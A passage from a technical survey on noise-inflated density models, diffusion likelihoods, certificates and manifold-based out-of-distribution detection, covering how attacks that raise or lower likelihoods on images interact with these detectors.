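Inflation adds noise to the data on purpose, so that the fitted density has a chosen thickness. Horvat and Pfister (2023), in *Density estimation on low-dimensional manifolds*, use it to recover the density along the manifold, which a flow can't learn directly. Their method has three steps:

1. Move each data point x by random noise in the normal directions only.
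2. Train an ordinary flow on the moved points, which now fill a region of the full space.
3. Divide the flow's density at x by the density of the noise at zero displacement.

For Gaussian noise of variance σ², the last step, called deflation, gives

log p(x) = log q(x) + (k/2) log(2πσ²),

where q is the flow's density, p is the density along the manifold and k is the number of normal directions. On the circle of radius 1 with σ = 0.01, the inflated log-density is 1.85 nats. Deflation subtracts 3.69 and leaves −1.84, the logarithm of 1/2π, which is the correct density per unit of length.

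The result is exact if the manifold is smooth enough to have a well-defined curvature, the noise does not depend on the position along the manifold, and almost every inflated point could have come from only one point on it. On the unit circle, noise spread evenly between 1 inwards and 1 outwards meets the last condition, because only the centre could have come from more than one point. If the noise reaches 1.5 inwards, every point within 0.5 of the centre has two possible origins.

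Horvat and Pfister prove that for any closed manifold with positive reach, some noise meets the condition. The reach is the largest distance from the manifold within which every point has a single nearest point on the manifold. For a circle, it is the radius.

Finally, the flow can learn the inflated density exactly only if the inflated region can be stretched smoothly into the whole space. Narrow, bounded noise turns the circle into a ring, and no continuous transformation can close the hole. The noise that fills the disc avoids this problem.

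Noise restricted to the normal directions requires knowing the manifold. Ordinary Gaussian noise doesn't, but it also blurs the density along the manifold. For a density p(t) along a straight line, the blurring changes p by about σ²p″/2, so the relative error is small only if

σ² ≪ 2p / |p″|.

Horvat and Pfister derive the general form of this condition and add that σ should be much smaller than the manifold's radius of curvature. Both conditions are necessary but not sufficient.

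One test used a circle of radius 3 with most of the data on one side. By the condition above, σ² has to be well below about 0.28 for Gaussian noise to work all around this circle. At σ² = 0.01, Gaussian noise and noise in the normal direction both recovered the density almost perfectly. At σ² = 1, Gaussian noise did badly, but noise in the normal direction still worked. Placing the circle in spaces of up to 20 dimensions hardly changed the best results. On spheres, spirals and other surfaces, the error was usually smallest at intermediate noise levels.

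Horvat and Pfister also trained a flow on the digit 1 from MNIST, assuming d = 8, and tested whether it gave other digits a lower likelihood. The distributions of log-likelihoods overlapped by about 7%. The noise had a variance of 0.1 (a standard deviation of 0.32 brightness levels), which is hardly more than dequantization adds. Leaving the noise out made no significant difference, which they take as a sign that the digits don't strictly lie on a low-dimensional manifold.

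This test used unfamiliar images, not attacked ones. Deflation can't help against an adversary, because with fixed k and σ it changes every log-likelihood by the same amount, so an attack that lowers the log-likelihood causes the same drop before and after deflation. The protection comes from the inflated density, so a developer who wants it has to choose σ to resist attacks instead of making it as small as the flow can tolerate. Horvat and Pfister suggest that noise in the normal directions could improve adversarial robustness, since Gaussian noise also blurs the density along the manifold.

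### Flows that account for the noise

Other methods also add noise before fitting but treat it differently afterwards. SoftFlow, by Kim and colleagues (2020), draws a noise level between 0 and 0.1 for each training example and gives it to the flow as an extra input. Horvat and Pfister explain that the flow then learns a separate density for each level. Setting the level to zero generates clean samples.

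An off-manifold standard deviation of zero is the worst choice for a detector, because the network must then compute the density that, by the instability theorem, must diverge as the model improves. A developer can evaluate likelihoods at 0.1 instead, without retraining. By the formula for a flat surface, a given perpendicular step away from the surface then lowers the log-likelihood a hundred times less than at 0.01.

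Postels, Danelljan and colleagues (2022), in *ManiFlow*, train an ordinary flow at a single noise level and clean its samples afterwards. For each noisy sample x′, they search for the x that minimises

−log p(x) + λ|x − x′|².

This search is a raising attack that penalizes distance instead of limiting it. On a flat surface with σ = 0.01 and λ = 50, it removes 99% of the normal offset. If the density along the surface is Gaussian with a standard deviation of 1, it also moves the sample 1% of the way to the mean, which slightly reduces variety along the surface. In an experiment on a circle, the gradients near the circle were almost perpendicular to it and deviated from that direction only where the density was very low. The search improves the samples but does not change the model's density, so the off-manifold variance an attacker faces is still that of the training noise.

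The denoising normalizing flow, an earlier method by Horvat and Pfister, divides the flow's hidden coordinates into two groups. As Razavi, Mehmanchi and colleagues (2022) explain in *Joint Manifold Learning and Density Estimation Using Normalizing Flows*, a second flow models the group meant to be unaffected by the noise, and a low-variance Gaussian models the group meant to capture it. Training also penalises the error when the flow rebuilds an image from the first group alone. The Gaussian's variance explicitly sets the off-manifold variance, but only in the hidden coordinates, which the flow can still stretch when it maps them to pixels.

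Razavi and colleagues use a similar division but penalise large errors less severely. For photographs of faces, they keep 500 of the 3,072 coordinates and describe beards, glasses, hats and backgrounds as off-manifold. The off-manifold directions therefore contain ordinary variation between real photographs, and a small variance there would make a person with an unusual hat look like an anomaly.

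Noisy injective flows (Cunningham et al., 2020) model the data as noisy. A generator produces an image from fewer hidden numbers than the image has pixels, then adds noise, and a second network learns to recover the hidden numbers from the image. Horvat and Pfister note that this is a special case of a VAE and that it learns only the inflated density. Setting a minimum for the generator's noise therefore gives the same protection as in other VAEs, with the same weakness if users see only a lower bound on the log-likelihood.

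No published work appears to have tested any of these flows against attacks on the likelihood. Kim and colleagues and Postels and colleagues worked largely on three-dimensional point clouds, and the others aimed to improve samples or densities.

### Diffusion noise levels

A diffusion model already describes a series of densities p_σ, one for each variance σ² of the added noise, ranging from nearly clean data to nearly pure noise. Choosing a noise level sets the off-manifold variance.

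Chen, Dong and colleagues (2024), in *Diffusion Models are Certifiably Robust Classifiers*, derive a lower bound on the log-density at any chosen level τ. In its simplest form, it applies to the average over noisy copies of an image x:

E[log p_τ(x + σ_τ ε)] ≥ C − Σ w_t E|h(x + σ_t ε) − x|².

In this formula, ε is standard Gaussian noise, not the attack budget, h is the denoiser, and the sum runs over the noise levels above τ. The weights w_t are roughly the gap between successive levels divided by σ_t³, so the lowest levels count most.

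On a flat surface, the chosen noise level σ_τ sets the off-manifold variance. An ideal denoiser returns the input to the surface, so a normal offset n adds |n|² to the error at every level. Integrating |n|²/σ³ over all levels above σ_τ gives |n|²/(2σ_τ²), which equals the penalty in a model with s = σ_τ. Leaving out the lowest noise levels therefore thickens the density without retraining.

Averaging over noisy copies also weakens attacks. By the argument used earlier for smoothed densities, a change of length ℓ can lower the exact average by at most

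(2bℓ + ℓ²) / 2σ_τ²,

where b is the distance from the image to the average of its denoised copies. Suppose b = 1 on CIFAR-10 and the attack changes every value by 8/255. At σ_τ = 0.1, the largest possible drop is 325 nats, compared with about 1,100 for a typical single noisy image. As before, the bound applies to a trained denoiser only as far as it matches the exact density.

At σ_τ = 0.25, the same attack on an image with b = 0 lowers the log-likelihood by at most 24 nats. An image of random pixels is a distance of about 16 from plain grey, and an offset of that size lowers the log-likelihood by about 2,000 nats, so the density can still be used to reject static. But 0.25 is also the standard deviation of brightness in CIFAR-10 as a whole. An abnormality that moves an image by a distance of 1 lowers the log-likelihood by only 8 nats, so a detector of small defects or lesions would lose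 most of its sensitivity.

### Certificates from noisy likelihoods

A certificate is a proof that no change below a certain size can alter a model's answer. Chen and colleagues produced certificates for classifiers that compare diffusion likelihoods under each class. They first bounded how fast the class probabilities can change. On CIFAR-10, this bound gave an average certified radius of only 0.156, measured as a Euclidean distance with brightness from 0 to 1, and could never certify more than 0.39. They had divided the log-likelihoods by the number of pixel values and noise levels, which leaves the winning class unchanged but makes the probabilities change more slowly, so this isn't a bound on the log-likelihood itself.

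They got larger radii from randomized smoothing. The classifier labels thousands of noisy copies of an image, and the most common label wins. If the winner's share is at least p_A and every other label's share is at most p_B, no change shorter than

R = (σ/2) [Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B)]

can alter the result, where Φ⁻¹ converts a probability to standard deviations of a Gaussian. The reason is that a short shift moves the cloud of noisy copies so little that most of it overlaps with the original cloud. Ordinary classifiers do badly on noisy copies, whereas a diffusion model has a density for exactly that noise level.

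Without attack, the best version correctly labelled 91.2% of 512 CIFAR-10 test images. Its certified accuracy, the share of images labelled correctly with a certificate of at least the given radius, was 82.2% at radius 0.25, 70.7% at 0.5 and 54.5% at 0.75. A radius of 0.5 covers changes of up to 2.3 brightness levels in every pixel value, while attacks commonly use changes of up to 8.

The method is slow because one image takes ten million network evaluations with 10,000 noisy copies, 100 noise levels and ten classes. (The paper states a hundred million, but its formula gives ten million.) Using the same noise for every class and discarding unlikely classes early reduced the work tenfold on CIFAR-10 and a thousandfold on ImageNet. *LipNeXt* (2026) notes that such certificates are only probabilistic, because the vote shares are estimates, and that they typically allow a false-certificate rate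 below 0.1%.

The certificate covers the label but not the log-likelihood, so an attack can make an image equally unlikely under every class without affecting the vote. The version with the best results also denoises the input before comparing it with the denoiser's output at higher noise levels. On a flat surface, this removes the input's offset normal to the surface before the comparison. This doesn't harm a classifier, because the offset contains little information about the class, but a detector built this way would ignore the distance from the manifold.

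The same theorem would cover a likelihood threshold if the system accepted or rejected each input by a majority vote over its noisy copies. Suppose 99% of an image's noisy copies clear the threshold at σ = 0.25. Then most copies will still clear it after any change to the image shorter than 0.25 × 2.33, or 0.58. This holds even if the density model is inaccurate, because the theorem makes no assumption about how each copy is judged. Likewise, an input rejected by a large majority stays rejected after any change within its radius. But an attack that raises the likelihood with no limit on the size of its change can go beyond the radius, where the theorem gives no guarantee.

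No later work seems to have built a certified classifier directly on these noisy likelihoods. *Robustifying Diffusion-Denoised Smoothing Against Covariate Shift* (2025) belongs to a related line of work that uses a diffusion model to clean each noisy copy of the input and then an ordinary classifier to label it.

### When a model with errors still samples near the manifold

All of these guarantees depend in some way on how errors in a trained network affect its density. In *When and how can inexact generative models still sample from the data manifold?*, Chandramoorthy and de Clercq (2025) studied the related question of why samples from diffusion models tend to drift along the data manifold instead of leaving it, despite errors at every step of generation.

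Their explanation is based on how small displacements grow or shrink as the model turns noise into an image. If the displacements that grow most end up tangent to the manifold, accumulated errors mostly move the sample along it. They prove that this alignment occurs under conditions that essentially require the last part of the process to pull samples uniformly towards the manifold. In an MNIST model, moving a generated digit along the most sensitive direction produced another recognisable digit, while moving it equally far along the hundredth most sensitive direction produced visible flaws. A flow-matching model that started from eight separate Gaussians lacked this alignment. The researchers stress that their conditions are sufficient but not necessary, and that nobody yet knows how common the alignment is.

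This result is less reassuring about likelihoods than about samples. For data with an ordinary density ρ, they show that small errors χ in the steps change the final density by

−ρ(x) Σ (div χ + χ · ∇log ρ),

where the terms in the sum come from the successive steps on the path that leads to x. The change is proportional to ρ(x), so where the density is practically zero, it stays practically zero and samples rarely appear. But dividing by ρ(x) gives the change in the log-density, which is the sum alone. Off the manifold the slopes in that sum are steep. At a normal offset of 0.5 with s = 0.01, the slope is 5,000 nats per unit of distance, so an error that shifts the last step by 0.01 changes the log-likelihood by about 50 nats. This is another reason not to take good samples as proof of accurate log-likelihoods. Chandramoorthy and de Clercq studied errors in the model, not adversarial inputs.

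### Choosing the variance for an unknown manifold

Statisticians who limit the eigenvalues of a mixture have not settled how to choose c. Rocci and colleagues call a sensible choice for a finite sample an open issue, because a strict limit can exclude the true mixture and a loose one lets in false solutions. Tan, Chen and Zhang, in *Consistency of the Constrained Maximum Likelihood Estimator in Finite Normal Mixture Models*, point out that Hathaway's guarantee can fail if the true mixture violates the limit, so they prefer to loosen it as the sample grows. This suits density estimation but not a defence, because an adversary's budget doesn't shrink when the developer collects more data.

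A defender can instead start from that budget. For a real image on the surface, s has to be at least ε/√(2B), the floor given earlier, where B is the image's margin above the threshold in nats. Calculating this floor doesn't require the manifold's dimension or curvature. In the PixelCNN detector described earlier, the average image has a margin of 3,500 nats. With that margin and changes of 8/255 on CIFAR-10 (ε = 1.74), s has to be at least 0.021, or 5.3 brightness levels, which is 18 times the standard deviation of dequantization noise. Refitting the model with this s changes the margins, so the developer has to repeat the calculation.

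Numerical stability sets another lower limit on σ. Horvat and Pfister ask that a flow stretch no direction more than 1,000 times as much as any other, so σ must be at least a thousandth of the largest stretching factor in the map that generates the manifold. For their circle of radius 3, the minimum is 0.003.

Curvature sets an upper limit on the variance, but this limit is harder to find. Horvat and Pfister propose estimating the curvature and the density from each point's nearest neighbours, but concede that these estimates may become unreliable in high dimensions. Distances between examples give a cruder check. After noise of standard deviation σ is added, a data point ends up closer to another point at distance w with probability Φ(−w/2σ), where Φ is the cumulative distribution of a standard Gaussian. For w = 1, this is about three in ten million at σ = 0.1 and 16% at σ = 0.5. If examples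 of different classes are often this close together, the larger noise level will merge the classes. Passing this check doesn't rule out a narrow bridge between classes, because an adversary can move an example straight towards another class, which random noise seldom does.

Deflation requires the manifold's dimension, but an error in the dimension cancels out if the developer sets the threshold from the log-likelihoods of clean data, because it changes the result by the same amount for every input. At σ = 0.01, that amount is 3.7 nats for each miscounted direction. The spread of the earlier estimates for MNIST's digit 1 corresponds to a difference of 284 nats.

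Guth and colleagues found that the dimension varies from image to image, so the normal directions' contribution to the log-density doesn't cancel when images are compared. All else being equal, an image with 100 more normal directions than another has an inflated log-density that is 369 nats higher at σ = 0.01 and 138 nats higher at σ = 0.1. Simple images have fewer ways to vary and so more normal directions, which gives them another advantage in likelihood. More noise reduces this advantage, but removing it would require an estimate of the dimension around each image.

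Horvat and Pfister found that a wide range of noise levels worked in their experiments, and suggest choosing σ² along with the other training settings. Choosing by held-out log-likelihood, as is usual, would give the least off-manifold variance that the data allow. To choose a noise level for a defence, a developer could instead attack the model at each level and compare the results. With a flow conditioned on the noise level, or a diffusion model, one trained network covers every level, so the developer would not need to train a separate model for each. At each level, the developer would set the log-likelihood threshold using clean images, then count how many of those images a lowering attack moves below it and how many unfamiliar inputs a raising attack moves above it.

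Such a search can rule out a noise level but can't prove one safe, since a stronger attack may exist. It may also show that no level stops both attacks, as in the earlier example where the floor on s was above the ceiling. In that case a single density isn't enough, and the detector needs a separate measure of distance from the manifold.

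## Measuring distance from the manifold separately, and attacks along it

A single log-likelihood combines an input's distance from the manifold with the density of the nearest part of the manifold, so a high density there can make up for a large distance. A detector with separate limits on distance and density flags any input that is too far from the manifold, even if the nearest part has a high density.

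In the earlier example with a hundred normal directions, a real point was 0.1 from the surface and an adversary could move it by 0.5. The developer wanted to accept the attacked point and reject everything farther away than 0.7, but no off-manifold variance achieved both. A limit of 0.6 on the distance itself does, because the attacked point can't get beyond 0.6, and an input at 0.7 is rejected however high the density is near it. A change of length ε alters the distance to any surface by at most ε, but it can alter a thin model's log-likelihood by thousands of nats.

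### Flows that learn a surface

Brehmer and Cranmer (2020), in *Flows for simultaneous manifold learning and density estimation*, built a flow that reports the two quantities separately. It divides its hidden coordinates into a group u, for position along the surface, and a group v, for displacement from it. To evaluate an input x, the model

1. runs the flow backwards to find u and v;
2. sets v to zero and runs the flow forwards, which gives a point x′ on the learned surface;
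3. reports the reconstruction error |x − x′| and the density along the surface at x′.

If J is the D × d matrix of derivatives of x′ with respect to u, the log-density along the surface is

log p(x′) = log p(u) − ½ log det(JᵀJ).

The reconstruction error gives a guarantee against raising attacks. Because x′ is on the surface, the true distance from x to the surface can't exceed |x − x′|. Any input with an error below 0.6 is therefore within 0.6 of the learned surface, however the adversary found it. But a large error doesn't prove that an input is far from the surface, because x′ need not be the nearest point. A lowering attack might make the flow produce an x′ far from the nearest point, and so raise the error by much more than ε. The developer could reduce this risk by searching for a closer point on the surface, starting from x′.

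The guarantee also depends on how accurately the surface is learned. Brehmer and Cranmer show that maximum likelihood can't be used to learn it. In their example, the data lie on a vertical line and the model projects every point onto a line of its own. Tilting the model's line away from the vertical brings the projected points closer together, which raises their density. A tilt of 60° raises the average log-likelihood by 0.69 nats, a tilt of 89.9° raises it by 6.4, and the increase grows without limit as the line approaches horizontal. They therefore fit the surface by minimising the reconstruction error and use maximum likelihood only for the density along it. In one of their experiments, on a noisy circle, the learned surface was accurate where data were plentiful but strayed from the circle where they were scarce. A distance limit could then reject rare but legitimate inputs.

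One test of outlier detection used a curved two-dimensional surface in three-dimensional space. The outliers were ordinary points with Gaussian noise of standard deviation 0.1 added to every coordinate. The area under the curve (AUC) was 0.987 for the best manifold-learning flow and 0.990 for an ordinary flow. Versions of the manifold-learning flow that learned the surface badly scored as low as 0.58. Measuring distance from the surface separately from density along it thus brought no improvement, but this test was unlikely to show one, because the outliers were random rather than chosen for their high density along the surface, and there was only one direction perpendicular to the surface.

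The determinant in the density formula is slow to compute for images. Ross and Cresswell (2021), in *Tractable Density Estimation on Learned Manifolds with Conformal Embedding Flows*, avoid this by building the surface only from transformations that preserve angles. Such a transformation stretches all d tangent directions by the same factor λ at each point, so the determinant term reduces to −d log λ. This makes it practical to train the surface and the density together, by minimising

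−log p(x′) + α |x − x′|².

Brehmer and Cranmer had warned that the tilted line, with its unbounded likelihood, is still a solution to a combined objective of this kind. Ross and Cresswell's training did not reach that solution, and it recovered both a sphere and the density on it. However, preserving angles makes the surface less flexible. On MNIST, their model's reconstruction loss was more than six times that of a manifold-learning flow, so a distance limit would have to be looser to accept real digits.

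### Detecting attacks by reconstruction error

Ordinary flows have no learned surface, but they can still reconstruct inputs badly, because rounding errors grow where the flow stretches space strongly. In *Out-of-Distribution Detection with Reconstruction Error and Typicality-based Penalty*, Osada, Takahashi and colleagues use this reconstruction error as a detector. They use Glow to map an image to a hidden vector z and back, and flag the image if the result differs too much from the original.

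They increase the error for unusual images by moving z before the return trip. For real images, the length of z is close to √D, or 55.4 for CIFAR-10. The method moves z towards that length by

λ ((|z| − √D) / √D)²,

where λ is 50 for CIFAR-10. Images attacked with a budget of 8 levels had a median length of 63.9, which gives a shift of about 1.2. An image whose length is off by 1 gets a shift of only 0.016.

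They tested this on adversarial examples from two standard attacks on classifiers. The AUC was between 0.92 and 1.00 across CIFAR-10 and two sets of larger photographs. For the Carlini–Wagner attack on CIFAR-10, the AUC was about 0.95, compared with 0.51 to 0.54 for a test that used only the length of z. The attack had lengthened one part of z and shortened another, and the changes cancelled out.

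These attacks targeted a classifier and were not designed to keep the reconstruction error low, so the result resembles PixelDefend's early success against attacks that ignored the density. Osada and colleagues leave adversarial examples on the manifold outside the scope of their work, but say that an adaptive attack might produce inputs that are on the manifold and have typical hidden vectors, which their method would struggle to detect. As described earlier, Behrmann and colleagues found invisible changes to photographs that made two flows fail to reconstruct them, and such changes would cause false alarms here. Running the same flow at higher numerical precision should also shrink the part of the signal that comes from rounding.

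An ordinary autoencoder, whose reconstruction error measures distance from a learned surface more directly, did poorly in the same tests, with an AUC between 0.50 and 0.62 on the CIFAR-10 adversarial examples. A likely reason is that the attacks moved images by less than the autoencoder's usual error. Changing every value in a CIFAR-10 image by 2/256 moves it by 0.43, whereas a reconstruction error of 0.05 per value already puts a real photograph 2.8 away from the surface. A distance limit can exclude inputs far from the manifold and still fail to detect small displacements.

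### Likelihood combined with local dimension

Measuring distance from the manifold doesn't help detect unfamiliar images if the model's learned manifold extends to them, as it seems to for house numbers in flows trained on photographs. In *A Geometric Explanation of the Likelihood OOD Detection Paradox*, Kamkari, Ross and colleagues (2024) propose checking the local intrinsic dimension instead, which is the number of directions in which the model's density is spread out around an input.

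They reason that a region can have high density and still produce almost no samples if its volume is small. Suppose a model in three dimensions puts 99% of its probability in a flat Gaussian, with standard deviations of 1, 1 and 0.001, and 1% in a rod-shaped one, with standard deviations of 1, 0.001 and 0.001. The density is about ten times higher at the centre of the rod than at the centre of the flat component, although only one sample in a hundred comes from the rod. The local dimension is 2 in the flat component and 1 in the rod, so it reflects the rod's smaller volume, which the density alone does not show.

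For a flow, they estimate the dimension by taking the Jacobian of the map from hidden vector to image and counting its singular values above a cutoff. These values are the factors by which the map stretches different directions. For a diffusion model, they add a little noise to the image many times and compute the score function at each noisy copy. The resulting vectors point back towards the manifold, so they estimate the number of normal directions by counting the independent directions among these vectors. Subtracting this number from D gives the dimension. They choose the cutoff by comparing the result with a simpler estimate from neighbouring training images, so the method needs no outliers.

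The test rejects an input if either its log-likelihood or its local dimension is too low. The table gives the AUC for flows using likelihood alone and using both measures.

| Training data | Outliers | Likelihood alone | Two-part test |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | SVHN | 0.063 | 0.936 |
| CIFAR-10 | CelebA | 0.391 | 0.655 |
| FashionMNIST | MNIST | 0.073 | 0.951 |
| SVHN | CIFAR-10 | 0.987 | 0.987 |

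For a diffusion model trained on CIFAR-10, the score with SVHN images as outliers rose similarly, from 0.064 to 0.944. These figures are somewhat optimistic because they use the best pair of limits at each false-alarm rate, which a developer can't know without examples of the outliers. Still, the test stayed accurate where likelihood already worked, unlike some rival methods. A ratio of two models' likelihoods scored only 0.302 when the models were trained on SVHN and the outliers were CIFAR-10 images.

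Kamkari and colleagues argue that poor fit is not the cause of the high likelihoods of unfamiliar images, because their models gave these images higher likelihoods than samples the models had generated. But a model that puts a little probability in the wrong place, as in Zhang and colleagues' examples, still fits the data imperfectly, so the two accounts seem compatible.

A raising attack now has to keep both the likelihood and the local dimension high enough, and these conditions conflict to some extent. In a flow, the log-likelihood falls by the sum of the logarithms of the singular values, so an input with more large singular values has a higher local dimension but a lower likelihood. But an adversary who starts from a plain image has thousands of nats to spare, so adding a faint texture might raise the local dimension to the level of real photographs before the likelihood falls below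 its limit. The published comparisons use ordinary datasets, so they don't show whether this would work.

### Densities of learned features

Other researchers keep the single log-likelihood but compute it on learned features. An encoder, usually a network trained to recognise images, turns an image into a few hundred or thousand features, and a diffusion model learns their density. A threshold on the log-likelihood works best when outliers are spread uniformly, and they may be closer to uniform in feature space.

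*Revisiting Likelihood-Based Out-of-Distribution Detection by Modeling Representations* used ImageNet photographs as the ordinary data and took outliers from four other collections. With 768 features from a vision transformer, the density's average AUC was 0.952 without class labels and 0.964 with them. The best competing method that used labels scored 0.962. The choice of encoder mattered more than the choice of detection method. With three convolutional encoders, the density's AUC was only 0.82 to 0.83 without labels, and with a transformer trained to fill in missing parts of images it was 0.64. In a test on microscope images of tissue, where tumours were the outliers, the AUC was 0.894 with an encoder trained on such images and 0.613 with one trained on ordinary photographs.

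Using classifier features, Järve and colleagues found that their CIFAR-10 model separated house numbers from CIFAR-10 images well, with an AUC of 0.933. Their diffusion model's density did badly on the 200-class version of ImageNet, but a single Gaussian fitted to the same features did better, with an AUC of 0.71 for similar outliers and 0.77 for clearly different ones. This supports their suspicion that the problem was the diffusion model rather than the features.

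An attacker can target the encoder instead of the density. The encoder reduces an image of 150,528 values to 768 features, so at any point there are at least 149,760 independent directions in which a very small change to the image leaves the features almost unchanged, and so has almost no effect on the density. A raising attack could start from random pixels and minimise the difference between their features and those of a real photograph. Evaluating the density would hardly slow the search, since it can be done for about 1,500 sets of features per second.

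Neither paper's main experiments include an attack on the encoder. *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment* (Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli, 2026) provides indirect evidence that one would succeed. Its experiments used CLIP, a model that gives images and text comparable features. A natural image and a vague matching caption typically have a similarity of about 0.3. Starting from random pixels, gradient ascent reached a similarity of at least 0.6 with "a photo of a cat", and did the same with a string of meaningless letters. These experiments did not use a density check, which might flag features with such an extreme similarity, but an adversary could stop the search earlier.

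### Uncertainty and paths in diffusion models

*EigenScore* (Shoushtari, Wang and colleagues, 2025) uses a diffusion model's uncertainty about the clean image behind a noisy one, rather than its likelihood. For an ideal denoiser, the covariance of the possible clean images equals the noise variance times the Jacobian of the denoiser. The method therefore nudges a noisy image slightly in a chosen direction, measures how far the denoised image moves, and repeats this to find the directions of greatest movement, where the model is most uncertain. It flags an image if the uncertainty in the top few directions is unusually large.

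The average AUC over 12 pairs of datasets was 0.869, compared with 0.817 for the next best method and 0.584 for a diffusion model's likelihood. The advantage was greatest for similar datasets. A model trained on CIFAR-10 distinguished CIFAR-10 from CIFAR-100, a related dataset with different classes, with an AUC of 0.884. Earlier diffusion methods reached at most 0.62.

The theory behind the method is weaker than these results. Shoushtari and colleagues show that a denoiser trained on the wrong data has a larger error than one trained on the right data. This doesn't support their conclusion that a denoiser's error is larger on unfamiliar images than on familiar ones, because an unfamiliar image may be easier to denoise. On a surface of dimension d, with noise of small variance σ², the uncertainty summed over all directions is about dσ², so it is smaller for simple images, where d is low.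 In their comparison, the total error gave an average AUC of 0.652, against 0.834 for the largest uncertainties alone. This method treats high uncertainty as suspicious, and the two-part test of Kamkari and colleagues does the same for low dimension, so a detector that used both would be harder for an adversary to evade.

Li, Qin and colleagues (2026), in *Geometry over Density*, use a single diffusion model for many detection tasks without retraining it. They add increasing amounts of noise to an image and record the noise that the network predicts at each level. They then calculate the total squared size of the predictions and the total squared change from one level to the next. They treat an image as suspicious if this pair of numbers is far from the pairs for about 100 ordinary images. The average AUC over 12 pairs of datasets was 0.937. The best competing method reached 0.931, although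 all the competing methods used models trained on CIFAR-10, even when the ordinary images were faces or house numbers. For CIFAR-10 against CIFAR-100, the AUC of *Geometry over Density* was only 0.547.

An adversary would only need to match two numbers here, and both are differentiable with respect to the pixels. The earlier argument of Zhang and colleagues implies that outliers with the same pairs of numbers as real images would go undetected, whatever they look like.

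### Attacks that stay on the manifold

Even a perfect measure of distance from the manifold is zero everywhere on it, so it can't exclude an attack that moves an input along the manifold. No choice of off-manifold variance can exclude one either.

Gilmer, Metz and colleagues (2018) showed in *Adversarial Spheres* that such attacks can work against a very accurate classifier. They trained a network to tell apart points on two concentric spheres in 500 dimensions, with radii 1 and 1.3. It made no errors on millions of random test points. But when they used gradients to search along the inner sphere, they found errors at an average distance of only 0.18 from a random starting point, while two random points on that sphere are about 1.41 apart.

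The cause is the geometry of high-dimensional spheres. If errors cover a fraction μ of a sphere of radius 1 in D dimensions, the average distance from a random point to the nearest error is at most about

Φ⁻¹(1 − μ) / √D,

wherever the errors are. For D = 500 and an error rate of one in ten million, this is 0.23. Improving the classifier enlarges the distance very slowly.

The same bound applies to a detector. If its threshold rejects a region that contains 1% of such a sphere, the average distance from a point on the sphere to that region is at most about 0.10, and an adversary can cause a false alarm without leaving the sphere. The bound depends on the dimension of the manifold, not that of the space around it. On a sphere whose surface has only 20 dimensions, which is within the range of the nearest-neighbour estimates for CIFAR-10, the average distance can be as large as 0.5. If images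 do lie on surfaces of such low dimension, they have some protection against attacks along the manifold. The highly textured images in which Guth and colleagues found thousands of free directions would have much less protection.

Evidence also suggests that attacks usually leave the manifold when they are not constrained to it. Khoury and Hadfield-Menell (2018), in *On the Geometry of Adversarial Examples*, trained classifiers on circles placed in spaces of increasing dimension. Most of the adversarial changes they found were within a few degrees of a normal direction. This is informative in the plane, where a random direction would be within 10° of the normal only one time in nine, but it is weak evidence with 500 normal directions, where almost every random direction is that close to normal. They argue that classifiers become more vulnerable with each additional normal direction because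 it gives the adversary another way to leave the data.

In their 2022 study, Xiao, Yang and colleagues reached a different conclusion for real images. They approximated the directions along the manifold by those in which the data vary most, and the directions off it by those in which the data vary least. Attacks confined to the large-variance directions fooled both ordinary and adversarially trained classifiers more often than attacks confined to the small-variance ones. This fits their formula for Gaussian models, by which adversarial training mainly increases the model's variance in the directions where it is smallest.

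Khoury and Hadfield-Menell measured which direction an unrestricted attack takes, while Xiao and colleagues compared how well attacks work when restricted to one kind of direction. Directions of large variance across a dataset also only roughly approximate the tangent directions at one image, and moving an image far along them can take it off a curved manifold.

Small-variance directions are still by far the best for an attack that only has to lower a log-likelihood. In the earlier example with s = 0.01, a step of 0.5 off the surface lowered the log-likelihood by 1,250 nats. The same step outwards along a tangent direction of variance 1, from a point one standard deviation from the mean, lowers it by only 0.6 nats. An adversary who has to fool a classifier without being caught by a density check would prefer the tangent step, because it barely lowers the likelihood. The results of Xiao and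 colleagues suggest that it may also be more effective against the classifier.

### The dimension of classifiers' concept regions

Salvatore and colleagues asked how much of image space a classifier assigns to a concept such as "cat". They collected images that the classifier gave to the class with more than 90% confidence, finding each by following the gradient from random pixels. They then measured how many directions these images varied in. For a standard CIFAR-10 network, the images varied in about 3,060 of 3,072 directions, compared with about 10 for natural images of one class. A nearest-neighbour estimate gave at least 500, compared with about 20 for natural images. For an ImageNet classifier, the images varied in over 130,000 of 150,528 directions.

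They conclude that the region for each concept fills so much of the space that any image is close to it, which would explain why small changes can fool a classifier. Across 18 networks, those with lower-dimensional regions were more robust to attack, though this is only a correlation. The measured dimension may partly reflect where the searches began. Each started from random pixels, which vary in all directions, so if the searches moved them only a little, the final images would vary in nearly as many. Even then, images that a network confidently classifies as cats would lie close to almost every image of noise.

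The finding concerns classifiers, whose probabilities sum to 1 over the classes for each image, so nothing limits how many images they can confidently call cats. A density has to sum to 1 over all images, which limits the volume of images that any threshold can accept. But a search can still find a tiny volume, as the earlier lock example showed. One could apply the same measurement to a density model by starting from images of random pixels, following the gradient of the log-likelihood until their log-likelihood passes the threshold, and then counting the directions in which the accepted images vary.
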